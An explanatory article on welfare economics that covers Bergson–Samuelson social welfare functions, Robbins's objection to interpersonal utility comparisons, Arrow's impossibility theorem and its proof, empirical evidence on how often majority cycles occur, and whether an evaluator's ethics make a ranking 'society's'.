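# Social welfare functions and whose preferences "society" expresses

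## What a social welfare function is

A social welfare function is a formula that ranks the states a society could be in. It takes a number for how well each member of the society fares in a given state and combines these numbers into a single score, with higher scores ranking higher. States with equal scores count as equally good, and a curve that joins them is called a social indifference curve. The idea belongs to welfare economics, the part of economics that evaluates economic arrangements as well as explaining them. Abram Bergson introduced it in 1938, and Paul Samuelson made it famous in 1947. Economists often write as if the ranking belonged to "society" and society preferred one policy to another as a person might. Critics reply that a society has no preferences of its own, and that the formula reflects the values of whoever wrote it.

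### States, orderings and utilities

The items in the ranking are social states. Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), took a social state to be a complete description of the goods each person has, the labour each person does, the resources that go into each kind of production, and collective activities from municipal services to "the erection of statues to famous men". Two states with the same total output are therefore different if the goods belong to different people.

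Each person has a preference ordering of these states. The ordering is complete, so for any two states x and y the person prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent. It is also transitive, so a person who prefers x to y and y to z prefers x to z. Arrow put no limit on the reasons for a person's preferences. Someone may consider only their own consumption, and Arrow called such an ordering the person's tastes. Someone else may care about equality, or about earning more than the neighbours, and an ordering that includes such standards expresses the person's values.

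Suppose a society has three members, Ana, Ben and Cy, and faces three policies for a powerful new technology. It can release the technology (R), delay it (D) or ban it (B). Ana likes release best and a ban least. Ben wants delay, and would rather have a ban than a release. Cy wants a ban, then release, then delay. Numbers can record all this:

| Utility | Release (R) | Delay (D) | Ban (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
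| Ana | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Cy | 5 | 3 | 6 |

These numbers are utilities. By the 1940s, most economists treated a utility as only a label for a state's place in someone's ordering, with higher numbers for states the person prefers. Ana's 10, 6, 1 could just as well be 3, 2, 1. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) describes the change from the older usage, in which utility meant satisfaction or happiness. On the newer view, a person's utilities summarise what he would choose, and his motives do not matter as long as his choices are consistent.

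Labels of this kind don't show whether Ana's 10 is more than Ben's 5. Saying that it is would be an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person is better off than another or gains more from a change. The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, ranks x above y if everyone prefers x to y, so it needs no such comparison. Almost nobody objects to it, but it can't rank any of the three policies in the example, because for every pair, someone prefers the first and someone else prefers the second.

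Real policies usually run into the same difficulty, including some that look like easy cases. Arrow's example was a tax on a single commodity. Under the usual assumptions, a government could abolish the tax and redistribute income so that everyone is better off. But it could do this in many ways, each favoring different people. The Pareto principle ranks all of them above the tax but doesn't rank them against each other, so it doesn't determine which one the government should choose.

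### Robbins's objection

English economists had long filled this gap by comparing one person's happiness with another's. Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians held that the best policy is the one that produces the greatest total happiness, and economists in that tradition argued that a pound does more good for a poor man than for a rich one. Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, attacked this argument in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). As Robbins laid it out, the argument starts from the premise that the more a person has of anything, the less he values one more unit of it. Applied to income, this is taken to mean that the last pound of a rich man's income has less utility than the last pound of a poor man's, so a transfer from rich to poor raises total utility, provided that it does not hurt production. Robbins accepted the premise as a statement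 about how one person orders his own uses of a good, but he rejected the step from there to comparing the utility of two different people.

Robbins's reason was that nobody could test such comparisons of satisfaction. Two observers who disagree about whether A prefers one good to another can ask A or watch what A does. But asking cannot settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, since each may claim the greater satisfaction. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and A cannot learn about B's mind by introspection. Robbins knew that people make such comparisons every day and that tax systems are based on the assumption of an equal capacity for satisfaction, but he attributed this to convention. If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower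 one, Robbins wrote, one could call the claim hateful but could not show that it was false. The comparison was "essentially normative" and had "no place in pure science". He added that even a proof that some policy raised total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to adopt it.

Other economists saw at once how much this would limit the advice they could give. *The Paretian System*, a history on the HET Website, recounts Roy Harrod's reply, which used the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, as an example. Economists had recommended repeal for generations, yet some people lost by it. Harrod argued that if nobody may weigh those losses against the gains, economists cannot give advice on this or on practically anything else. Robbins answered in 1938, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, that their differences mattered very little in practice. He had never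 wanted economists to avoid ethics, only to notice when they had moved from science into ethics. Decades later he said he would defend the repeal because it widened markets and gave people greater liberty of choice. That defence does not require comparing utilities, but it is still a value judgement.

Ian Little, writing in 1950, disagreed with Robbins's view that the comparison is not a matter of fact. For Little, saying that a pound matters more to a poor man than to a rich one was an ordinary empirical judgement of the sort people make from one another's behaviour. That seems fair as far as it goes, and it makes Robbins's flat claim that there is no way of comparing satisfactions look too strong. But a formula also requires a measure of how much more the pound matters, and attempts to measure this have tended to assume the answer. One proposal was to count the steps of preference that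 a person can distinguish. d'Aspremont repeats a counterexample from Luce and Raiffa: one voter ranks a hundred candidates in fine detail and finds 99 steps between the two who are actually standing, while another cares about a single issue and sorts all hundred into two camps. Counting steps lets the first voter decide the outcome, though nothing in the count shows that he feels more strongly.

Not everyone still accepts the objection. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement about the world has meaning only if it can be tested, did great harm to welfare economics when economists applied it without reflection. Robbins's own conclusion was milder than that doctrine. He allowed that people could defend equal treatment by appeal to convenience or to ultimate standards of value, as long as they did not present the defence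 as a finding.

Economists in the late 1930s therefore wanted a way to rank the states that the Pareto principle leaves unranked, without presenting a value judgement as a measurement. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to do this with no value judgements. Kaldor's test counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. Tibor Scitovsky soon showed that this test can rank x above y and also y above x. Little objected that few people would call it an improvement when the rich gain enough to compensate the poor but keep the money. Bergson, by contrast, accepted that a full ranking needs value judgements and gave economists a way to state them explicitly.

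### One formula, many rankings

That place is the function W(u₁, ..., uₙ), where u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n members and W is any rule that turns the list into one number. The notation already contains an assumption. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, explain, the function starts out as a ranking of whole allocations of goods. One can rewrite it in terms of utilities alone only if two states always rank equal when every member is indifferent between them. The Pareto principle adds that W must rise when everyone's utility rises. Beyond that the form is open, and three forms come up again and again:

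- the sum, W = u₁ + ... + uₙ, which is the utilitarian function;
- the minimum, W = min(u₁, ..., uₙ), which looks only at the worst-off member and which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls;
- the weighted sum, W = a₁u₁ + ... + aₙuₙ, in which the weights a₁ to aₙ set how much a unit of each person's utility counts.

Here is what they do with the utilities of Ana, Ben and Cy, using weights of 1 for Ana and 3 each for Ben and Cy:

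| Function | R | D | B | Top policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 14 | 11 | Release |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | 1 | Delay |
| Weighted sum (1, 3, 3) | 28 | 30 | 31 | Ban |

The social indifference curves show where the functions differ. Leaving Cy out for now, we can plot Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical one, in a diagram economists call utility space. Release is at (10, 1), delay at (6, 5) and a ban at (1, 4).

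For the sum, the indifference curves are straight lines that fall one unit for every unit to the right. Release and delay lie on the same line, since 10 + 1 and 6 + 5 both equal 11. Moving from release to delay takes 4 from Ana and gives 4 to Ben, which leaves their sum unchanged. Cy then breaks the tie in favour of release. With weights of 1 and 3, the lines are still straight but flatter, because one unit for Ben now offsets three for Ana. Moving from release to a ban takes 9 from Ana and gives 3 to Ben, so these two options lie on the same line, each with a score of 13.

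For the minimum, each curve is a right angle with its corner at a point where the two utilities are equal. Release and the ban both lie on the curve with its corner at (1, 1), release on the horizontal arm and the ban on the vertical one. Raising Ana's utility under release from 10 to 1,000 would not move the point to a higher curve, because Ben would still have 1. The slope of a social indifference curve is the rate at which a gain to one person offsets a loss to another.

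All three functions satisfy the Pareto principle. If a fourth policy gave Ana, Ben and Cy each more than they get from a ban, it would rank above a ban on every row of the table. Boadway and Bruce (1984) call a value judgement weak when it is broadly accepted, like the Pareto principle, and strong when it is controversial, like Rawls's rule for the worst-off. In those terms, the functions share a weak judgement and differ over strong ones. The technology and the three people's preferences are the same on every row, so whether release, delay or a ban ranks first depends on whether someone decided to add up what each person gets, look at the worst-off, or count Ben and Cy three times.

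Even "add" is not a complete instruction. Ben's utilities of 1, 5 and 4 are labels for an ordering, and 2, 10 and 8 label the same ordering equally well. With those numbers in the table, the sums become 17 for release, 19 for delay and 15 for a ban, so delay now wins even though nothing about Ben has changed. Fleurbaey and Mongin describe Samuelson's remedy, which is to change the form of W whenever the labels change, so that the ranking of the states stays the same. Here the new W would halve Ben's number before adding it. But if W must be adjusted to preserve the ranking, the ranking had to come from something other than the labels.

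Doubling Ben's labels has the same effect on the sum as giving him a weight of 2, so we cannot tell from the sum whether someone is claiming that Ben feels things twice as strongly or deciding that he should count twice. Robbins's wording shifted from the first idea to the second. In the first edition of the *Essay* he wrote that in our hearts we do not believe men equally capable of satisfaction, and in the second that we do not regard different men's satisfactions as "equally valuable".

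### Two objects under one name

Arrow also used the name "social welfare function", but for what Fleurbaey and Mongin call an "identically named, but distinct concept". Arrow's function is a rule that takes a profile, which is a list of one preference ordering for each member of the society, and returns a social ordering. The rule must do this for every profile that could arise, not only the actual one.

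If ties are allowed, there are 13 ways to order three policies, so three people can have 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 different profiles. Arrow's rule must produce a social ordering for every one of them, while Bergson and Samuelson needed a ranking only for the profile that describes the actual preferences of Ana, Ben and Cy. Samuelson himself used the figure of 2,197 to show how large this difference is.

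From here on, "social welfare function" means the Bergson–Samuelson object, a function that ranks social states for one given society. Arrow's object is called an "aggregation rule", following List's *Social Choice Theory*. (d'Aspremont, following a suggestion of Arrow's, calls it a constitution.) The distinction matters because Arrow's theorem is that no aggregation rule meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Whether the theorem also undermines social welfare functions is a separate question, on which Arrow and Samuelson disagreed for more than fifty years, according to Igersheim (2019).

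The evaluator of a social welfare function is the person or body whose value judgements fix its form and weights. For Ana, Ben and Cy, the choice of evaluator may determine whether the technology is released. Economists have disagreed about whose judgement should pick the function. Arrow wanted the social ranking to come from the members' own orderings, by a rule that would work whatever those orderings were. Bergson and Samuelson let any evaluator supply the ethics, as long as the function made them explicit. James Buchanan denied that a social ranking exists, since only individuals have preferences. John Harsanyi proposed the ranking that a person would choose if he had an equal chance of being any member of the society.

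## Arrow: a ranking built from everyone's rankings

If a ranking is to belong to a society and not to an evaluator, the members' own rankings are the obvious place to start. Ana, Ben and Cy have one each:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Release | Delay | Ban |
| Ben | Delay | Ban | Release |
| Cy | Ban | Release | Delay |

The simplest way to combine the rankings is to compare the policies in pairs and rank x above y when more people prefer x to y. Ana and Cy prefer release to delay, and Ana and Ben prefer delay to a ban. A ranking that puts release above delay and delay above the ban must also put release above the ban. But Ben and Cy prefer the ban to release, so the three two-to-one majorities form a cycle rather than a ranking.

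The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. An option that beats every other option in pairwise votes is now called a Condorcet winner. There isn't one here, although each of the three people has a consistent ranking. They can still decide by voting in rounds, but the result depends on the order of the rounds. If they vote first on release against delay, release wins and then loses to the ban. If they start with delay against the ban, delay wins and then loses to release. Whichever policy enters last wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the policy.

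Arrow started from the same cycle in his 1950 article, with disarmament, cold war and hot war as the options, and asked whether some other rule could always produce a consistent ranking. He proved that no rule can do so while meeting a few conditions that seem hard to reject.

### What Arrow asked of a social ranking

Arrow listed four ways a society can make choices: voting, the market, dictatorship, and convention, such as a religious code. Under a dictator or a code there is only one will to follow, so the choices can be as consistent as one person's. Voting and markets combine many wills, and Arrow asked whether the result could be equally consistent. In his sense, a community chooses consistently if it has one complete and transitive ordering of all the options, settled in advance, and picks the highest option available. If a ban ranks first but turns out to be unenforceable, the ordering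 already determines whether release or delay comes next.

Much traditional philosophy treated the social good as something that exists independently of what anyone wants, a view Arrow called Platonic. He noted that people had used this view to justify government by an elite, though he did not think the two were necessarily connected. The utilitarians instead treated the social good as a composite of individuals' desires, and Arrow kept that idea but dropped their measurement of happiness. On his approach, an ordering counts as social only if a rule derives it from the members' orderings, and a rule that returns the same ordering whatever the members want amounts to the Platonic view.

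The orderings that go into the rule express people's values, including their views about how others should live. Arrow saw that many people would want to exclude some of these views because they concern things that are none of the person's business. But he could find no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land and his distaste for "heathenism in Central Africa". Deciding which preferences count is itself a value judgement, so he included all of them.

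The theorem has four conditions in its usual modern form, which goes back to the 1963 edition of Arrow's book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951):

- **All profiles.** The rule returns a complete and transitive social ordering for every profile, whatever combination of rankings the members hold.
- **Pareto.** If everyone prefers x to y, x ranks above y.
- **Independence.** The social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y, and not on where anyone puts a third option.
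- **No dictator.** No member's strict preferences become the social ones at every profile.

Arrow proved that, for a finite society of two or more people with at least three options, no aggregation rule meets all four conditions. In 1950 he derived the Pareto principle rather than assuming it. He used independence and two other assumptions, that an option doesn't fall in the social ranking when it rises in people's own rankings, and that no social preference is fixed regardless of what the members want.

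Combining everyone's rankings becomes difficult only when there are three or more options. For two options, as List recounts, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule that gives a result for every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes in votes.

Independence is the condition people question most. Arrow defended it with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their rankings. He thought the officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and use the rest of each ranking, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He was less sure of the condition when it applied to tastes for goods. Suppose everyone agrees on a fair division of bread and wine in which wine-lovers get more wine and less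 bread, and then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration", but he presented this as his own value judgement, as he did all his conditions. A rule that met them would still rest on somebody's view of what makes a procedure fair, though not on a view of which policy is best.

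### Why the conditions conflict

The proof shows what follows when part of society can determine how two options are ranked. A group is decisive over x against y if society ranks x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, whatever the others prefer.

If a group can determine the social ranking of one pair of policies when everyone else disagrees, it can determine the ranking of every pair. Suppose all the group's members prefer release to delay, everyone else prefers delay, and the social ranking puts release above delay. By independence, it does so at every profile with the same split over those two policies. Now consider a profile at which the members rank release first, delay second and the ban third, while everyone else ranks delay above both of the other policies. Release ranks above delay socially because the split over that pair is the same, and delay ranks above the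 ban because everyone prefers it. By transitivity, release ranks above the ban. This holds however the outsiders rank release against the ban, and by independence only individual rankings of those two policies affect their social ranking, so the group is decisive over release against the ban.

A similar argument shows that the group is decisive for the ban over delay. This time the members rank the ban first, release second and delay third, and the outsiders put both the ban and delay above release. The social ranking puts the ban above release because everyone does, and release above delay because the group does, so it puts the ban above delay. Repeating these two arguments shows that the group is decisive over every pair of policies.

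The other half of the proof shrinks the group. By the Pareto principle, the whole society is decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts. Give everyone in one part Ana's ranking, everyone in the other part Ben's, and everyone outside the group Cy's. Both parts prefer delay to the ban, so delay ranks above the ban. That leaves the question of where release goes:

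- If release ranks above the ban, the people with Ana's ranking have got their way against everyone else, since nobody else prefers release to the ban. By the spreading argument, they are decisive over everything.
- If release does not rank above the ban, it must rank below delay, because delay is above the ban. Only the people with Ben's ranking prefer delay to release, so they are the ones who are decisive over everything.

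Either way, a smaller group is decisive. We can keep splitting the decisive group, and in a finite society this ends with one person, who is a dictator. The argument uses the profile that produced the majority cycle at the start of the section.

Arrow's article proves the two-person case, and Ana and Cy can illustrate the last step. Arrow first uses a spreading argument to show that when two people disagree over a pair, the rule must rank the two options equal, since otherwise one person would become a dictator. Ana and Cy both prefer release to delay, so release ranks above delay. They disagree over delay and the ban, so those two rank equal, which puts release above the ban. But they also disagree over release and the ban, so those two must rank equal as well, which contradicts the ranking of release above the ban.

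### What the theorem excludes

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work at every profile, so it implies little about any one decision. Majority voting satisfies the Pareto principle and independence and has no dictator. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) explains that majority voting fails only because some profiles lead to a cycle. D'Antoni, and later Livson and Prokopenko, have proved that Arrow's theorem formally generalises Condorcet's paradox. Three people can rank three options without ties in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of them and a complete and transitive ranking in the other 204.

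The theorem does not imply that real decisions are dictatorial, because a dictator in Arrow's sense gets his way at every profile, including those where everyone else is against him. Suppose Cy changed his mind and ranked the ban first, delay second and release last. The majority ranking would then be delay, ban, release, which is Ben's own ranking. Ben would still not be a dictator, because he would lose the vote between release and delay if Ana and Cy both preferred release.

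It also doesn't follow that someone outside the society imposes the ranking. Arrow called a rule imposed if, for some pair, x ranks at least as high as y whatever the members want, even when all of them prefer y. A religious code that settles the matter in advance is an example. Under his 1950 theorem, a rule must be "either imposed or dictatorial", but only if it meets his other conditions and returns an ordering however people rank three of the options. The modern version excludes imposed rules from the start by assuming the Pareto principle. An evaluator who writes down a social welfare function need not be a dictator in Arrow's sense either, because the evaluator's ethics are not one of the orderings that go into the rule. Arrow and Samuelson disagreed about whether the theorem matters for such a function at all.

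List describes two influential readings of the result. The political scientist William Riker took it as a mathematical proof that populist democracy, in which elections reveal the will of the people, is impossible. Amartya Sen concluded that rankings alone carry too little information for good social choices. Riker's conclusion seems much too strong if the profiles that cause trouble hardly ever occur. Sen's conclusion doesn't depend on how often they occur, and it suggests one of the four ways out.

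### Four ways out

In 1950, Arrow himself preferred to restrict the profiles. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, had shown two years earlier that majority voting can't cycle if people's preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along one line so that each person has a favourite point on it and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner.

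The natural line for the technology runs from release through delay to a ban. Ana's and Ben's preferences are single-peaked on it, but Cy's are not, because he prefers both release and a ban to delay. Perhaps he thinks a delay would have the drawbacks of both. Rearranging the line doesn't help, because someone ranks each policy last, whichever one goes in the middle. Ben ranks release last, Cy ranks delay last and Ana ranks the ban last. But if Cy ranked delay second, all three people's preferences would be single-peaked on the original line, Ben would be the median voter and delay would beat both other policies.

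But the rule now works only for a society whose members see the issue in roughly the same way. Economists' usual assumption that people care only about their own consumption doesn't guarantee such agreement. Arrow gave the example of two people dividing ten units of each of two goods. In three possible divisions, one of them gets 5 units of the first good and 1 of the second, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3. No bundle contains at least as much of both goods as another, so a person who wants more of everything could rank the three in any order, and so could the other person. Self-interest settles each person's ranking only in a world with a single good. Arrow concluded that people would need social and ethical norms similar enough to prevent the paradox.

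**Giving up independence.** Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed a points rule. With three options, each person's favourite gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0, and the totals give the social ranking. The Borda rule always produces a complete and transitive ordering, so it can't cycle. For Ana, Ben and Cy, release, delay and the ban get 3 points each, a tie that is consistent but doesn't help anyone choose.

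A small change shows a drawback of the rule. Suppose that Ben moves the ban from second place to first and changes nothing else. The ban now has 4 points, release has 3 and delay has 2. Release has moved above delay, although nobody has changed how they rank those two. Arrow gave a more awkward example with three voters and four candidates, where each voter's ranking gives the candidates 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w and the third ranks them z, w, x, y, so x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If y drops out and the remaining three get 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie with 7 each, even though every voter had ranked y below x.

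Defenders of this sensitivity usually say it is useful because it picks up how strongly people feel. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives the example of an electorate in which 60 per cent rank A first, B second and C third, and 40 per cent rank B first, C second and A third. A beats B in a direct vote, but B wins under the Borda rule. The minority may have put C between B and A because they strongly prefer B to A, or just because they like C, so the number of options in between isn't a reliable measure of how strongly they feel.

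A society could give up a full ordering and rank only the pairs on which everyone agrees. In the example, this leaves all three policies unranked. Sen examined a rule that treats every disputed pair as equal. It satisfies the Pareto principle and independence and has no dictator, but the equalities aren't transitive, since release can equal delay and delay can equal the ban while everyone prefers release to the ban. The rule also gives every person a veto, because one objector can stop any option from ranking above another. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if only strict social preference has to be transitive, any rule that meets Arrow's remaining conditions lets some group decide the ranking of any pair its members agree on, and gives each member a veto.

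One could also accept the cycles. Arrow thought dropping consistency would have such radical consequences that it was worth seeing what followed from keeping it. Barbaro and Kurella mention the argument that cycles protect minorities, since a group that loses today can hope to join a different majority tomorrow, and James Buchanan denied that a society ought to be consistent in the way a person is. But accepting cycles gives power to whoever sets the agenda.

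**Comparing people's gains and losses.** Arrow pointed out that his first and third conditions together rule out interpersonal comparisons, and he restated the theorem to make this explicit. In his 1951 book, quoted by List, he wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". If we drop that restriction and treat the utilities of Ana, Ben and Cy as real quantities, the cycle disappears. As before, the sum puts release first and the minimum puts delay first. Both rules give a complete and transitive ranking at every profile of utilities, both satisfy the Pareto principle, and neither has a dictator. They also keep a version of independence, since the ranking of two policies depends only on the utilities people get from those two.

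Someone has to make the comparisons between people. The minimum requires judging who is worse off, and the sum requires judging how much one person gains compared with another's loss. Someone also has to choose between the sum and the minimum, which disagree about the best policy here. List reports Sen's view that the extra information may be justified when a planner is judging how well off people are, and notes that a rule based on rankings alone is easier to defend as a way of voting. If ballots asked people how much they would gain, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

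The members' preferences alone can determine the ranking if they have the right structure. Otherwise, a rule that avoids cycles must either use information that the rankings don't contain or let irrelevant options affect the result. How much this matters in practice depends on how often cycles occur.

### How often majorities cycle

If every ranking were equally likely, three voters ranking three options would produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6 per cent. The rate would approach 9 per cent in a large electorate, and it would rise with the number of options. But people's preferences aren't random, and cycles are hard to spot because few voting systems record complete rankings.

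In a well-known case from January 1925, the US Senate was debating what to do with a federal dam and nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. It could lease the site to a private company, have the government run it, or refer the question to a commission. John Neufeld, William Hausman and Ronald Rapoport argued in 1994 that the recorded votes show a cycle among the three options. This is better evidence than most early examples because it comes from actual votes rather than guesses based on a survey.

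Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey of the literature found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, a little over 9 per cent. He still considered the paradox's practical importance unsettled. The figure combines small committees with national electorates and is probably too high, because researchers who find a cycle have more reason to publish than those who don't.

Collections of actual ballots avoid that problem. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, gathered 182 elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices, and only one of them lacked a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, used larger collections, with some of the same American elections among them:

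| Ranked ballots | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

In the first three rows, 16 of 1,936 elections, or 0.8 per cent, had no Condorcet winner. This is an upper limit on cycles among the leading candidates, because a tie can also leave an election without a Condorcet winner. The figure for the online polls is much higher, at 26 per cent, but these polls are much smaller. Those with a Condorcet winner had 33 ballots on average for nine options, so ties must be far more common than in a public election, and the 26 per cent is not an estimate of how often cycles occur. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) uses a different measure for elections with several seats. It checks whether there is a set of candidates,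 as many as there are seats, who each beat everyone outside the set. Only 18 of 1,079 elections had no such set.

The one election that Graham-Squire and McCune found was for a Minneapolis council seat in 2021, with roughly 10,000 voters. According to Todd and Volić, in head-to-head comparisons Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. The city eliminates the weakest candidates in rounds, and this method elected Worlobah. If Arab had not run, Gordon would have won, so the method violated independence.

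Surveys let researchers study countries where voters don't rank candidates on the ballot. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. About 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking. They found no cycle that left a parliamentary election without a Condorcet winner. Among the 41 presidential elections they found one, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates and found that five formed a cycle.

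Their explanation is that voters judge parties largely by their distance on a left–right scale, so few people rank the party in the middle last. Among 938 respondents in the 2017 Dutch election, for example, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both of these narrow results would produce a cycle, but that would take more people who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only 50 respondents did so. Preferences don't have to be exactly single-peaked to prevent a cycle, as long as rankings like that one are rare.

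These results are strong for elections and leave Riker's reading with little support there, but they don't carry over as easily to every choice among social states. Parties compete along a few familiar lines of conflict, whereas a policy may split people in several ways at once, and cycles are even harder to avoid when people divide money. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cy have 100 to share and each wants as much as possible. In a majority vote, a split of 55, 45 and 0 loses to one of 0, 55 and 45, because Ben and Cy both gain. That split loses to 45, 0 and 55, because Ana and Cy gain, and that one loses to the first, because Ana and Ben gain. Arrow thought an inconsistent result very likely if everyone judged social states only by their own consumption. Welfare economics is largely about choices of this kind, so a low rate of cycles in elections is only partly reassuring.

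### Whether talking it over helps

Discussing an issue might make a society's preferences single-peaked and so prevent cycles. People who still disagree about what to do may come to agree on what the choice is about, such as cost against environmental damage. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this with nine deliberative polls. In each, a random sample of the public received balanced briefing material, spent a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and answered the same questions before and after. The polls covered thirteen issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy, with 132 to 343 people in each sample.

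The researchers measured the largest proportion of people whose preferences were single-peaked on the same line. For Ana, Ben and Cy the proportion is two-thirds, the lowest possible for three options without ties. Across the thirteen issues it rose by 0.101 on average. It rose by 0.141 on issues that had received little public attention and by 0.116 on those with a moderate amount, but fell by 0.006 on the three most prominent ones. The largest change was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their tax revenue, where the proportion rose from 0.515 to 0.803.

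Learning seems to be part of the reason. On the ten issues where the researchers could measure knowledge, the share rose by 0.147 among people who knew a lot at the end and by 0.052 among the rest. Agreement about the best option fell slightly on average, so people did not simply converge on the same favourite. This fits the idea that discussion gives people a shared understanding of the choice. On the most prominent issues, people had probably heard most of the arguments already, so a weekend of discussion could change less.

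List and colleagues found a Condorcet winner on every issue, both before and after the discussions. There were therefore no cycles at the top of the ranking to remove, so none of this shows that deliberation removes actual cycles. But on eight of the thirteen issues, the winner changed. The same people, under the same rule, produced a new social ranking by the end of the weekend, so even a ranking that comes entirely from the members depends on when they are asked and what they have heard by then.

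## Bergson and Samuelson: one evaluator's ethics

Bergson and Samuelson meant their social welfare function to state one person's ethics, and they said so from the start. Arrow, by contrast, looked for a ranking that the members of a society could produce together. Critics who object that a social welfare function reflects its author's values are repeating a point that Bergson and Samuelson had already published. The only remaining question is whether that point weakens their idea.

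### Whose ethics

Bergson introduced the function in *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1938). Economists in the Cambridge tradition of Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou had worked out conditions for the best use of a country's resources, and some of these conditions depended on adding up everyone's satisfaction. Bergson wanted to know which conditions rested on which value judgements. He started with a function of everything people consume and all the work they do, left its form open, and introduced the judgements one at a time. Any set of judgements that can rank every state of the economy would work, and there are infinitely many such sets. Bergson wrote that an economist studying a particular community should choose a set that is compatible with the values that prevail there.

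Samuelson dropped even that restriction. In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) he took the function to express some ethical belief and did not ask where the belief came from. It might belong to a benevolent despot, a complete egotist or God, and he wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible". Francis Bator, who wrote a well-known exposition of the theory in 1957, remarked that the function could be "yours, or mine".

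Igersheim's archival history of the dispute with Arrow includes later letters in which Samuelson said that every such function is "imposed", as all ethics is. He was not conceding Arrow's technical point, because a function that satisfies the Pareto principle is never imposed in Arrow's sense. Under that principle, the evaluator's ethics affect the ranking only when the members of society disagree.

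On Bergson's version, if nearly everyone in Ana, Ben and Cy's community believes that the worst-off come first, an economist can use the minimum and truthfully report that the function expresses values people hold there. But if the members disagree about ethics as much as they do about the technology, the economist needs a way to combine their ethical views before any values can count as prevailing, which is Arrow's problem again. Samuelson's version avoids this problem, but its function is connected to the community only because it ranks outcomes for that community.

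In the 1950s Little and Bergson defended the arrangement by describing whom the economist works for. Mongin's *Is There Progress in Normative Economics?* reconstructs their reasoning. The function expresses an ordering that some person holds about the society, not one that the society holds. That person is the economist's client, perhaps an official planning a tax reform or a citizen deciding whether to support it. The client supplies the value judgements and the economist works out what they imply. It isn't strange for one person's judgements to form a consistent ranking, so the economist doesn't have to explain how a whole community could have one.

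Mongin thinks this gets the history wrong, because welfare economists more often had the community itself in mind as the client. He also thinks it defines the economist's job too narrowly. A client might hold any ethics, including one that rejects the Pareto principle, and if the economist accepts whatever the client brings, welfare economics shrinks to "the menial task of teaching how to maximize a function". Real clients don't arrive with a complete ranking, so the economist has to help them build one out of partial judgements. That requires knowing which judgements are compatible, so theorems like Arrow's are relevant after all.

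Still, the picture of the client correctly describes what an economist can claim. Suppose an economist tells Cy, "If you put the worst-off first, delay is the best policy." Cy can check that, and Ben or Ana can reject the "if" without disputing any fact. But if the economist drops the condition and says that society prefers delay, the claim no longer follows from anything the economist knows. The charge that the function expresses one person's values is a serious objection only to this second claim.

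### The evaluator and the dictator

The dictator in Arrow's theorem is a member of the society, and an evaluator can choose a function under which no member is a dictator. Choosing the function therefore doesn't make the evaluator Arrow's dictator, although some people conclude that it does.

The evaluator chose weights of 1 for Ana's utility and 3 each for Ben's and Cy's, which made the social ranking ban, delay, release. None of the three people ranks the options that way.

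The unweighted sum ranks release first, delay second and the ban third, exactly as Ana does. This match is a coincidence of which policies are on the list, though it makes the sum look more suspicious. If a fourth policy gave Ana 12, Ben 0 and Cy 3, she would prefer it to release, which gives her only 10, but the sum would rank it below release, by 15 to 16. The evaluator counts everyone's utility equally, and Ben and Cy together would lose more than Ana would gain.

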